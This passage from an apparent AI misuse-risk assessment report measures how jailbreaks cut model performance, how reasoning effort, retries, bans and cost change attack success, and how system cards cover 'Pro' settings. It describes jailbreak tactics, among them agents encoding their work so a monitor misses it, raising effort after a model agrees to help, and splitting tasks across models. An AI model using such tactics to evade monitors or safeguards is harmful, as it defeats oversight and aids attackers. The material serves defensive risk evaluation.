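| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 88.7% | 83.5% | 5.9% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 67.6% | 64.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 70.8% | 62.4% | 11.9% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 75.8% | 62.7% | 17.3% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
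| Average | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Most of the headline improvement comes from changing the model. Going from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in the standard set-up reduces the loss by 21.7 percentage points, and raising the effort reduces it by another 3.7. The split might look different if the researchers had also tested Haiku at maximum effort.

The loss shrank on four of the five question sets. It grew on CloningScenarios because higher effort improved normal performance more than jailbroken performance. The larger loss did not make the model safer, since jailbroken accuracy still rose by more than 10 points. On GPQA Diamond, the jailbroken model at maximum effort scored 87.3%, while the same model in the standard set-up without a jailbreak scored 85.9%.

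The CloningScenarios result is also uncertain. The baseline scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, so the rise from 75.8% to 97.0% amounts to seven more correct answers. The researchers also capped output at 16,384 tokens in every run. These questions are long, and a model that writes out a decoded version before reasoning may use up much of its allowance. The cap could have made the tax at maximum effort look larger than it was.

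Even in the standard set-up, nearly all of the prompting strategies asked the model to reason in its visible reply, so the comparison is between prompted reasoning and the model's own thinking at full effort. Higher effort did little when the prompt asked for an immediate answer and supplied the beginning of it. With such a prompt and no jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored 56.1% on GPQA Diamond in the standard set-up and 59.1% at maximum effort. An assessor who changes the effort setting but keeps a prompt like this could wrongly conclude that effort makes no difference.

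The study tested only two set-ups, so it can't show how the tax changes between low, medium and high effort. It also can't show whether a weaker model would benefit more from extra thinking, because it would have time to decode the question, or less, because it couldn't decode the question at all.

### Reasoning-heavy tasks and agents

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that mainly test memory. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biosecurity questions. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each question set requires by subtracting the score for immediate answers from the best score with a prompt that asks for reasoning. The difference was about 25 points for GPQA Diamond and 1 point for the biosecurity questions. For the three strongest models, the five sets ranked in nearly the same order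 by this difference as by loss.

Five question sets are too few to prove the pattern, and they also differ in length and subject. In mathematics, Nikolić and colleagues found no steady rise in the tax from school problems to the hardest competition level. A jailbreak therefore doesn't necessarily lower performance more on harder problems, and the extra loss in Anthropic's test may come from the model having to decode the text and reason about it at the same time.

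Jailbreaks reduced performance more when the model worked as an agent, which requires reasoning through many steps. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. It scored 58.6% with no jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of its performance, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on single questions. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, depending on the jailbreak.

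The average of 40% is weak evidence of how much ability a skilled attacker would lose. The researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and they acknowledge that an attacker who put in more work might preserve more of the agent's ability. They also told the agent to encode all its work so that a monitor wouldn't notice the attack, but it did so in only about 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the encoding. A monitor would probably have stopped many of these runs, and an agent that followed the instruction fully might have done worse. Until there is better evidence, an assessor of agent misuse could report results for taxes of both 2% and 40%.

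### Whether stronger reasoners give more harmful answers

The tax measures correctness on harmless questions, while other studies grade the harmful answers themselves. These studies can show whether reasoning makes an answer more detailed and easier to act on, but they can't establish that the instructions would work.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, treat the chance of a jailbreak and the harmfulness of its output as two separate dimensions. In their model, the harmfulness of a text is the sum over its topics of

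(how harmful the topic is) × (how much detail the text gives).

Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes a model less likely to produce dangerous content but adds detail to whatever it does produce, so the expected harm can go up or down. The mathematics can't show which, because both effects rest on assumptions. They assume that the content a model rules out by reasoning is more dangerous than average, and they treat the added detail as a natural result of reasoning.

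They then compared three reasoning models with similar ordinary models. The reasoning models answered harmful requests less often in almost every case. Language models and human volunteers judged pairs of replies to the same request, choosing the more harmful and specific one. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the reasoning model's reply won more often, with draws counted as half a win for each side.

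| Pair | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge | Llama as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and GPT-4o | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.73 |
| QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 1.01 | not tested |

Ten of the eleven ratios favour the reasoning model, but several are close to 1. The highest, 1.73, means that o1-preview won about 63% of the comparisons. Lu and colleagues attribute the one exception to QwQ's partial refusals, which tend to lose to full answers. The ratios therefore reflect willingness to answer as well as usefulness, and the real difference in usefulness may be larger.

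In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated how useful unsafe answers are from how often a model gives them by comparing answers only to questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a Llama model retrained on R1's reasoning with the original Llama 3.3. Two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer, rated the reasoning models' answers as more helpful to the person making the harmful request. The reasoning models had resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than their ordinary counterparts.

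Zhou and colleagues also had each model try to deceive a simulated victim in a series of phishing conversations, and used a language model to grade each model's skill from 0 to 5. The average was 2.89 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.17 for DeepSeek-V3. The retrained Llama scored 1.96 and the original 1.61. The largest difference was in persuasion, where R1 scored 3.78 and V3 scored 2.58.

Automatic graders may give higher scores to longer, neatly structured answers, which the reasoning models usually produced. An answer with ten confidently worded steps can look more dangerous than one with three and still be wrong. The paired models also differ in training, as in Krishna and colleagues' study, so the results show that stronger reasoners tend to give more harmful answers but don't isolate the effect of reasoning effort.

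In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closer to that by switching thinking on and off in the same Qwen3 models. They sent 1,128 harmful questions without jailbreaks and rated how dangerous each answer was and how easily someone could act on it. Thinking made answers riskier in the smallest model and in the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. In the mid-sized models, it made answers less dangerous and harder to act on, and the models refused more often.

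Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to very capable models' tendency to help with any request. They tested only one model of that size, so the reversal may be specific to it. Their ratings also cover refusals, so mid-sized models may have scored as safer because thinking led them to refuse more often, not because their remaining answers were less useful.

### Two ways effort raises usefulness

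More effort can make a successful attack more useful by improving the model's normal performance, *C*(*b*), or by reducing the tax. Both happened in Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6. Average jailbroken accuracy rose from 68.8% to 76.5%, a factor of 1.11. Normal accuracy rose by a factor of 1.075, and the share of it that remained under the jailbreaks rose by a factor of 1.03, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from better normal performance and a third from the smaller tax.

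The second effect has a ceiling, because the tax can't fall below zero.

| Starting tax | Example | Most that usefulness could rise if the tax disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | Opus 4.6, single questions | 13% |
| 33.1% | Haiku 4.5, single questions | 49% |
| 40% | Opus 4.6, agent tasks | 67% |

Normal performance can rise by much more than that, as it did on Shi and colleagues' security task. For a strong model answering single questions, the capability curve will usually matter more than the tax. The tax could matter a lot for agents, but Anthropic's preliminary test didn't compare effort settings.

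More effort can sometimes increase the tax. If a "think less" attack works, jailbroken performance will stay roughly the same as the effort setting rises while normal performance improves, so *t* will rise too. An assessor who measures the tax at the default setting and applies it to the highest one would then overestimate the danger. If the attack leaves the reasoning intact, the assessor may instead underestimate the danger.

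To measure the jailbreak tax, the assessor should run the same questions with and without the jailbreak at each effort setting, using attacks that get past the safeguards at that setting. Open-ended questions with checkable answers are better than multiple choice because they leave little room for guessing. The assessor should choose the best prompting strategy on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. Otherwise, the highest of ten scores will partly reflect luck, especially on a set as small as CloningScenarios.

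Detecting a small tax takes many questions. If normal accuracy is 80%, a tax of 5% lowers it to 76%. An assessor would need about 1,700 independent questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, though fewer will do if both conditions use the same questions. If running that many is too expensive, a cautious alternative is to set *t* to zero. For a model whose true tax is 11.4%, this would overstate the usefulness of a successful attack by only about 13%.

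## Combining the measurements into one risk estimate

An assessor multiplies *s*, *C* and *t* for each setting to get *P*(*b*), the chance that one attempt yields useful help. Estimating harm from this takes more judgement, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on best practice. The example in this section therefore uses only arithmetic that a reader can check, and all its inputs are invented.

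### One model at three settings

Suppose an assessor tests one model with one jailbreak on one set of tasks, and gets these invented results:

| Effort | *s* | *C* | *t* | Useful help per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.4% |
| Default | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Maximum | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 2.6% |

At maximum effort, for example, the calculation is 0.04 × 0.70 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.0258.

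The risk per attempt nearly doubles between low and maximum effort. Attack success falls by 60%, but a successful attack becomes 4.6 times as useful, because *C* × (1 − *t*) rises from 0.14 to 0.644.

Changing one value of *s* can change which setting is worst. If *s* at maximum effort is 0.02 instead of 0.04, useful help at that setting drops to 1.3% and the default becomes the worst setting. If *s* at low effort is also 0.15 instead of 0.10, low effort becomes the worst, at 2.1%. No setting is the worst for every model, so an assessor who tests only maximum effort, assuming that the most capable setting is the most dangerous, will be wrong about some models.

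In the original example, maximum effort is the worst setting as long as *s* at maximum effort is above about 3%. Measuring a rate near 4% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 independent attempts, so a small test may not show whether *s* is above that threshold.

### Repeated attempts

Few attackers stop after one attempt. If attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a good answer, the chance of at least one useful answer in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − *P*)^20. With the original numbers, the chance is about 25% at low effort, 32% at default and 41% at maximum.

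Attempts are rarely independent, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the 2.6% success rate at maximum effort is an average over ten requests, one of which succeeds 26% of the time while the other nine never do. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds is then about 10%, not the 41% expected if attempts were independent, and further attempts add almost nothing.

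Coding agents show how large this effect can be. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave several models chains of 20 programming requests, with eight attempts at each chain. The models completed 39% to 67% of chains per attempt. If attempts had been independent and the chains equally hard, even a model at 39% would have completed 98% of the chains at least once. The models actually completed 60% to 84% at least once, and every model failed all eight attempts on 19 of the chains. Switching models also helps less than one might expect. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if their failures had been unrelated.

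*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the general pattern, using mathematics problems and harmful prompts. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems usually shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because the hardest problems account for a growing share of the failures.

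Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this pattern into a forecast. They try each harmful request a limited number of times, then fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to how success rates vary between requests. If *A*(*n*) is the share of requests that the attack has broken within *n* tries, then for a larger number of tries *N*

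1 − *A*(*N*) ≈ (1 − *A*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

The fit gives α. The larger α is, the faster the share of unbroken requests shrinks with more tries. If an attack has broken 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.3 (again invented), it should break about 80% within 1,000.

In tests of three attacks on two older models, the method predicted the result at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed success rate gave an error of 12.04 points. That approach underestimates the risk because it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. The best attack also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

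Bans reduce the value of retrying. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently banned, the chance of useful help within 20 attempts falls to about 11% at low effort, 15% at default and 19% at maximum.

Most banned attackers can open another account, so a ban usually delays an attack rather than ending it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring that delay separately. In their main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time instead. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which sets the size of the penalty. If an attacker needs 100 answers at 10 a day, and getting past the safeguards for all 100 adds 25 days, the project takes 35 days instead of 10. The assessor then estimates how many attackers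 would give up before day 35.

Detection can also make later attempts less likely to succeed than earlier ones. Clymer's hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, so an attack that works one day may fail the next. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The 41% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and an assessor should replace it with results from real sequences of attempts wherever possible.

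### Fixed spending

Giving every setting 20 attempts favours the expensive ones, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make many more attempts at low effort. Suppose an attempt costs $1 at low effort, $3 at default and $10 at maximum, and the attacker has $200. The last column also includes the 10% risk of a permanent ban after each failure.

| Effort | Attempts for $200 | Average cost of one useful answer | Chance of useful help, no bans | Chance of useful help, with bans |
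|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | $71 | 94% | 12% |
| Default | 66 | $156 | 72% | 16% |
| Maximum | 20 | $388 | 41% | 19% |

Without bans, low effort yields by far the most successes for the money. An attempt at maximum effort is only 1.84 times as likely to succeed as one at low effort, so it's worth paying for only if it costs less than 1.84 times as much. It often costs more than that. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench. The largest increase in their study was 42-fold.

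When accounts can be banned, the order reverses. Every failure puts the account at risk, whatever the attempt cost, so the attacker does better to raise each attempt's chance of success. Strict account measures may therefore push determined attackers towards higher effort, and an assessor shouldn't assume that they will use the cheapest setting.

Low effort is also poor value for a task the model cannot do at that effort. If *C* is zero, *P* is zero, and no number of attempts will help. An average *C* can hide such tasks. An average of 0.20 may mean that the model solves every task one time in five, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, an attacker who needs one of the unsolved tasks has to pay for more effort. The assessor should therefore calculate cost per useful answer separately for each task, or at least for easy and hard tasks.

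### Different settings for different steps

An attacker can change the effort setting during an attack or keep it fixed, so their best chance of success is at least as high as it is at the best single setting. Accurate measurements at single settings therefore give a lower bound on the attacker's best chance of success.

In the example, that bound could be well below the true risk. Suppose the attacker starts the conversation at low effort, where the jailbreak works 10% of the time, and raises the setting to maximum once the model has agreed to help. If the model keeps helping and answers as well as it normally does under the jailbreak at maximum effort, the chance of useful help is 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.92 = 6.4%, about two and a half times the 2.6% for the worst single setting. Many models won't keep helping, since they may refuse at the higher setting and classifiers may screen each new reply.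 An assessor can find out by testing this change of setting. Until then, 2.6% and 6.4% are reasonable low and high estimates for this jailbreak.

Mixing effort settings within a task is practical. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose the effort for each step of an agent's work. This used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than running every step at high effort, with little loss of success. In one example, running every step at low effort reduced the performance of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b by nearly 20%. They aimed to cut the cost of ordinary tasks, but an attacker could use the same method to make more attempts on the same budget.

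People can divide work between models in the same way. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) gave difficult but innocent-looking subtasks to a leading model with strong safeguards, and easy but malicious ones to a weaker model with poor safeguards. Together, the models produced vulnerable code and hacking scripts at much higher rates than either did alone. People can similarly divide work between effort settings on one model if it has weaker safeguards at low effort and is more capable at high effort.

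To estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, the assessor has to combine the chances of its steps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ask experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did, and multiply these probabilities. If an attacker has two independent ways of completing a step, with chances *p* and *q*, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). An assessor who assumes the attacker can change settings can use the setting most favourable to the attacker at each step, provided that the choice at one step doesn't affect the next.

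### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each factor comes from a limited number of tests, and the errors combine when the assessor multiplies. For independent measurements with fairly small errors, the relative errors add as squares:

(error of *P* ÷ *P*)² ≈ (error of *s* ÷ *s*)² + (error of *C* ÷ *C*)² + (error of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*))².

"Error" here means standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose the assessor measured *s* with 1,000 attempts and *C* with 200 tasks, and that *t* has a standard error of 4 percentage points. At maximum effort:

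- *s* is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.0062, or 15% of its value.
- *C* is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.032, or 5%.
- 1 − *t* is 0.92 with a standard error of 0.04, or 4%.
- The relative error of *P* is then about 17%, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1.9% to 3.6%.

Most of that uncertainty comes from *s*, so extra jailbreak attempts would reduce it more than extra capability tests would. The same calculation gives 1.4% to 2.6% at the default setting. The ranges overlap, and there is about a 10% chance that the default setting is the more dangerous one.

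For larger errors or more complicated formulas, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a plausible value for each factor, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the range. In each round, the program takes all its values from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. An assessor comparing effort settings should likewise draw the same prompts for every setting in each round.

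The factors can also be correlated across requests, and then multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data. At maximum effort, for example, *s* averages 0.04 and *C* averages 0.70. That average for *s* could come from a jailbreak that works on 8% of attempts for half of the requests and never for the other half.

- If *C* is 0.4 for the requests it works on and 1.0 for the rest, useful help is 1.5% per attempt.
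- If those values of *C* are the other way round, useful help is 3.7%.

The formula gives 2.6% in both cases. The assessor can avoid the error by multiplying the factors for each request, or each group of similar requests, and then averaging the results.

None of these ranges accounts for a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. One new attack could raise *s* tenfold, so it's better to show that possibility as a separate scenario than to widen the range to include it.

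### Severity and the attacker's alternatives

Useful help matters only as far as it leads to harm that would not have happened otherwise. Clymer and colleagues calculate this as

extra harm = attacks attempted × damage per successful attack × (chance of success with the model − chance without it).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product, with further factors for how widely the developer releases the model and how many additional attacks the model makes possible.

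To continue the example, suppose 100 attackers a year each make 20 attempts with the model at maximum effort, so about 41 of them get useful help. Attackers who get help succeed 10% of the time, compared with 4% for those who don't, and each successful attack does $500,000 of damage. The model then adds 100 × 0.41 × 0.06, or about 2.4 successful attacks a year, and $1.2 million of damage. At low effort, it adds about 1.5 attacks and $0.7 million.

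Now suppose that another tool already lets these attackers succeed 9% of the time. At maximum effort, the model then adds only 0.4 attacks and $0.2 million. In this example, the attackers' alternatives change the estimate by a factor of six, while the effort setting changes it by a factor of less than two. Measuring the alternatives carefully would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring the effect of effort carefully.

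Studies with human participants can supply the chances of success with and without a model. In one study described by CSIS, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing the whole series of steps. A model can therefore greatly improve written protocols yet add little to the risk if the attacker lacks practical skill.

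Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) reached a similar conclusion about chatbots as hacking assistants in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. The models they tested complied with about 90% of disguised requests and answered about half correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as only moderate, because the help mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. The newest model tested dates from October 2024, and the researchers warned that better ones could change the conclusion.

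Severity needs a separate estimate because a task's difficulty doesn't reliably predict the damage it can do. Severity may also depend on reasoning effort, if a more capable answer lets the attacker choose a bigger target. Murray and colleagues warn that rare, catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find these hard to judge. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a given amount. Their own estimates are still rough. For one ransomware scenario, human experts and language models playing experts disagreed about how much AI raises the risk, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and the researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

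### Common errors

- Multiplying figures from different models, tasks or settings. Even within the table for the invented model, combining *s* from one row with *C* and *t* from another can give anything from 0.6% to 6.4%. Figures from different models can be further off still.
- Using a success rate from many tries as if it came from one. At maximum effort, the invented jailbreak gets through at least once in 20 tries 56% of the time. An assessor who enters 0.56 as *s* and then allows for 20 attempts will get a chance of useful help close to 100%, instead of 41%.
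- Comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one attack on the model Vicuna led another by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 tries and the other had one. When they allowed each attack five, which also meant simplifying the first attack's search, it trailed by 50 points.
- Relying on a lenient grader. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu succeeded 96.0% of the time in the same study if any reply without a refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged the content. Many of the replies from Vicuna just translated the request back into English. Repeated attempts make such mistakes worse. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, it will report a false success in 18% of sets of 20.
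- Mixing up two meanings of "attempt". In Clymer's model, an attempt is a project on which someone spends more than two weeks, whereas in a jailbreak test it may be a single message. Multiplying the yearly number of projects by the success rate of one message leaves out all the other messages the attacker would send.

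## Judging whether a published evaluation covers the settings on sale

Most people who need to judge a model's risk can't run the tests themselves. They rely on the system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. They have to work out whether the card's results apply to the settings an attacker can buy.

### Checks to make

For each result, the reader should note the effort setting, any limit on tokens or turns, the number of attempts and how the evaluators scored them, the tools the model had, and which safeguards were active. The reader can then compare these settings with those of the strongest product on sale. If customers can get more effort, longer runs, more attempts or better tools than the evaluators used, the score may be too low.

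An effort setting means little without a token count, because models can use very different numbers of tokens at the same setting. OpenAI found that at medium effort, GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Which of two models looks stronger can also depend on how many tokens they use. On ExploitGym, which requires working attacks on known software flaws, GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol when both used similar numbers of output tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol could make use of many more tokens, and its best score was higher (30.3% compared with 22.1%), so it was the better tool for an attacker who could pay for the extra tokens.

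Turn limits vary just as much between cards. According to OpenAI, the security firm Pattern Labs allowed GPT-5's reasoning model 50 turns per hacking challenge. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described tests by Irregular at xhigh effort with up to 1,000 turns. The difference in scores therefore reflects a twentyfold increase in the limit as well as a better model.

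A run can also be short because the model stops early. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the small version of GPT-5's reasoning model did noticeably better than the full version. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model's runs were typically shorter. The full model's score was therefore not the upper limit for the GPT-5 family.

The number of attempts matters most when successes are rare. OpenAI first ran one of these network scenarios 16 times with its ChatGPT agent, without success. For the GPT-5 card, it ran the scenario 30 times, and the agent succeeded once. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, 16 runs will all fail 58% of the time. In cards that score repeated attempts, "pass@1" is the success rate of a single attempt, "pass@12" is the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds, and "cons@32" is the score for the most common of 32 answers.

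Evaluators sometimes give a model fewer resources than an attacker would have. CVE-Bench tests whether models can break into free and open-source web applications. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI ran it without providing the applications' source code, so the model had to probe the applications from outside. An attacker could download the code. The test is useful for judging attacks on private software, but it may understate what the model can do against the applications in the benchmark.

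For capability tests, the safeguards should be off, and the developer should explain in the card how it counts refusals. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 63.3%, or 90.0% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model passed depended on how refusals were counted. Testing a "helpful-only" version doesn't always solve this problem. OpenAI reports that SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5 on questions about human pathogens, and the helpful-only version scored 42.9% while the ordinary version scored 53.7%. When a developer has tested both versions, the higher score is the better estimate of capability.

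Some tests use higher settings than customers can buy. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities at a higher "verbosity", a setting that controls the length of replies, than its programming interface offered. This makes the results more cautious in that one respect, but it doesn't account for a product that runs the model several times in parallel.

### The dispute over "Pro"

When OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, it also offered GPT-5 Pro, which uses parallel computation. It relied on the ordinary version's safety results for Pro, except in biology, where it tested Pro too. OpenAI explained that parallel computation can raise scores on some tests and that GPT-5 was already near the threshold for "High" biological capability.

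The card shows the scores in charts, and its commentary doesn't discuss Pro separately. However, its remarks about all the models tested put limits on how well Pro can have done, assuming that each chart included it:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments, every model beat the median expert's 22.1%.
- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.
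- On the questions about hands-on knowledge, OpenAI's older o3 did best, and no model beat 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers.
- On questions about unpublished protocols, the ordinary version of GPT-5's reasoning model did best, one percentage point ahead of o3.

Parallel attempts therefore didn't raise GPT-5 above the 42% or 80% mark, and they didn't improve its result on the last test. OpenAI's decision did not depend on these results. It treated the model as "High" whether or not it ran in parallel, and applied the same safeguards to both versions.

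The practice drew a public complaint in March 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two versions, Thinking and Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed out that the system card covered only Thinking. They found no public safety tests of Pro, and offered to bet that OpenAI had not tested its safety as thoroughly as Thinking's.

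Part of their evidence was that Pro was probably the best model in the world at several relevant skills. It scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also led on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, with 89.3% compared with 85.9% for Gemini and 84.0% for Opus. It came second to Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

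These comparisons show that Pro was strong, but not how much it gained from parallel computation, because they leave out GPT-5.4 Thinking. More relevant evidence came from the previous version. The pair ran a biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking by mistake, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed a large improvement. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Opus 4.6 did with tools. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro eight weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so they guessed that the best model for sensitive biology had been on sale for about two months without published safety tests. They didn't give Thinking's score on the same questions, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

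After readers responded, they added a correction saying that OpenAI had omitted separate cards for Pro models since at least o3-pro, that other people had already objected, and that Pro was probably software running on top of Thinking rather than a new model. They kept their recommendations, arguing that the complete system mattered and that OpenAI itself charged much more for it and listed it as a separate model. They proposed that a team of one to three people run a standard set of existing safety tests on every major model released without a substantial card.

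One commenter set out what they took to be OpenAI's reasoning. Pro uses the same underlying model to generate several lines of reasoning, then selects the best. If OpenAI has already judged that model safe to release, even to someone who builds malicious software around it, then OpenAI's own software can't make it unsafe. Mahajan and the co-author replied that OpenAI had tested Pro separately for GPT-5, and that outsiders couldn't know whether it should have done so again.

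OpenAI later wrote in its card for GPT-5.5 that it usually treats the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for Pro, but tests Pro separately where the parallel setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. The commentator thezvi reviewed that card in *GPT 5.5*, found this approach acceptable in most cases, and promised to mark the places that looked suspicious.

### When the ordinary version is a good proxy

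The commenter's argument that the ordinary model's results cover Pro holds only if evaluators tested that model with about as much computation as Pro uses. OpenAI came close to this for hacking puzzles. It ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on each puzzle 16 times and reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. Since an attacker can tell whether an exploit works, this score already accounts for picking the best of 12 attempts. Pro might still do better by combining ideas from several runs, but the score already includes a large part of its advantage.

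Most of the biology tests don't meet the condition. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI used the most common of 32 answers on the hands-on knowledge questions, and a single attempt on the other three tests for the "High" threshold. Sol scored 79.2% on the knowledge questions, just below the 80% threshold. It scored 44.4% on faulty protocols, below a threshold of 54%. Parallel runs might raise a single-attempt score like this one, but they might also have no effect. In OpenAI's study of its open-weight model, taking the most common answer didn't improve scores on multiple-choice biology questions.

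How much an exact score matters depends on the decision it affects. If a developer already applies the safeguards for a "High" model, a higher score within that level doesn't change them. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, so Pro would have needed different treatment only if it had reached the next level, "Critical". That seems unlikely for cybersecurity, since OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed four of 15 network scenarios in all 16 trials, and Irregular measured an average success rate of 11% on long attack scenarios. Mahajan and the co-author also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. Their complaint is strongest when it concerns disclosure, because outsiders who track dangerous capabilities need to know what the best system on sale can do, even when the score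 would not change the developer's decision.

Attack success needs a separate argument, because it depends on how Pro chooses among its runs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pro makes eight independent runs, each with a 4% chance of giving a harmful answer, and that the user sees one result.

| How Pro chooses | Chance that the user gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| One run at random | 4% |
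| What most of the runs did | less than 0.001% |
| A full answer over a refusal, whenever there is one | 28% |

The ordinary model's attack success rate is an accurate proxy in the first case, far too high in the second and far too low in the third. The cards describe Pro only as a setting that uses parallel computation, so a reader can't tell which case is closest. A selector that rewards helpful answers could bring Pro closer to the third case.

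An attacker could get the same 28% by sending the request to the ordinary model eight times, but that would produce seven or eight visible failures, any of which might lead to a ban. Pro would make the eight runs in response to one request. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5 scanned users' messages, calls to outside tools and the final output. If it didn't also scan the answers Pro discarded, those failures may not have counted against the account.

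Anyone with access to the ordinary model can estimate the size of these effects. The commenter suggested sending it the same request many times, having a model choose the best response, and comparing that with a single response. An assessor who has already made ten parallel attempts per task has most of the data needed. The selection method will differ from OpenAI's, but a large difference between the single response and the chosen one would show that the proxy is unsafe to use for that kind of task.

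### What the GPT-6 Astra card states

OpenAI's reporting of effort has improved. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with reasoning effort. Its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra continues this for hacking but is less clear in other areas. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 also gives some results at several effort settings.

| Tests of GPT-6 Astra | Effort given in the text | Attempts and limits |
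|---|---|---|
| Obeying restrictions and not deceiving users | maximum | repeated runs |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | several levels | five attempts, with full credit if any achieves a complete attack |
| ExploitGym | results by number of output tokens | a cap on tokens, none on time |
| Attacks on a real browser and operating system | "Ultra" | up to 64 helper agents; success after 12 to 41 hours |
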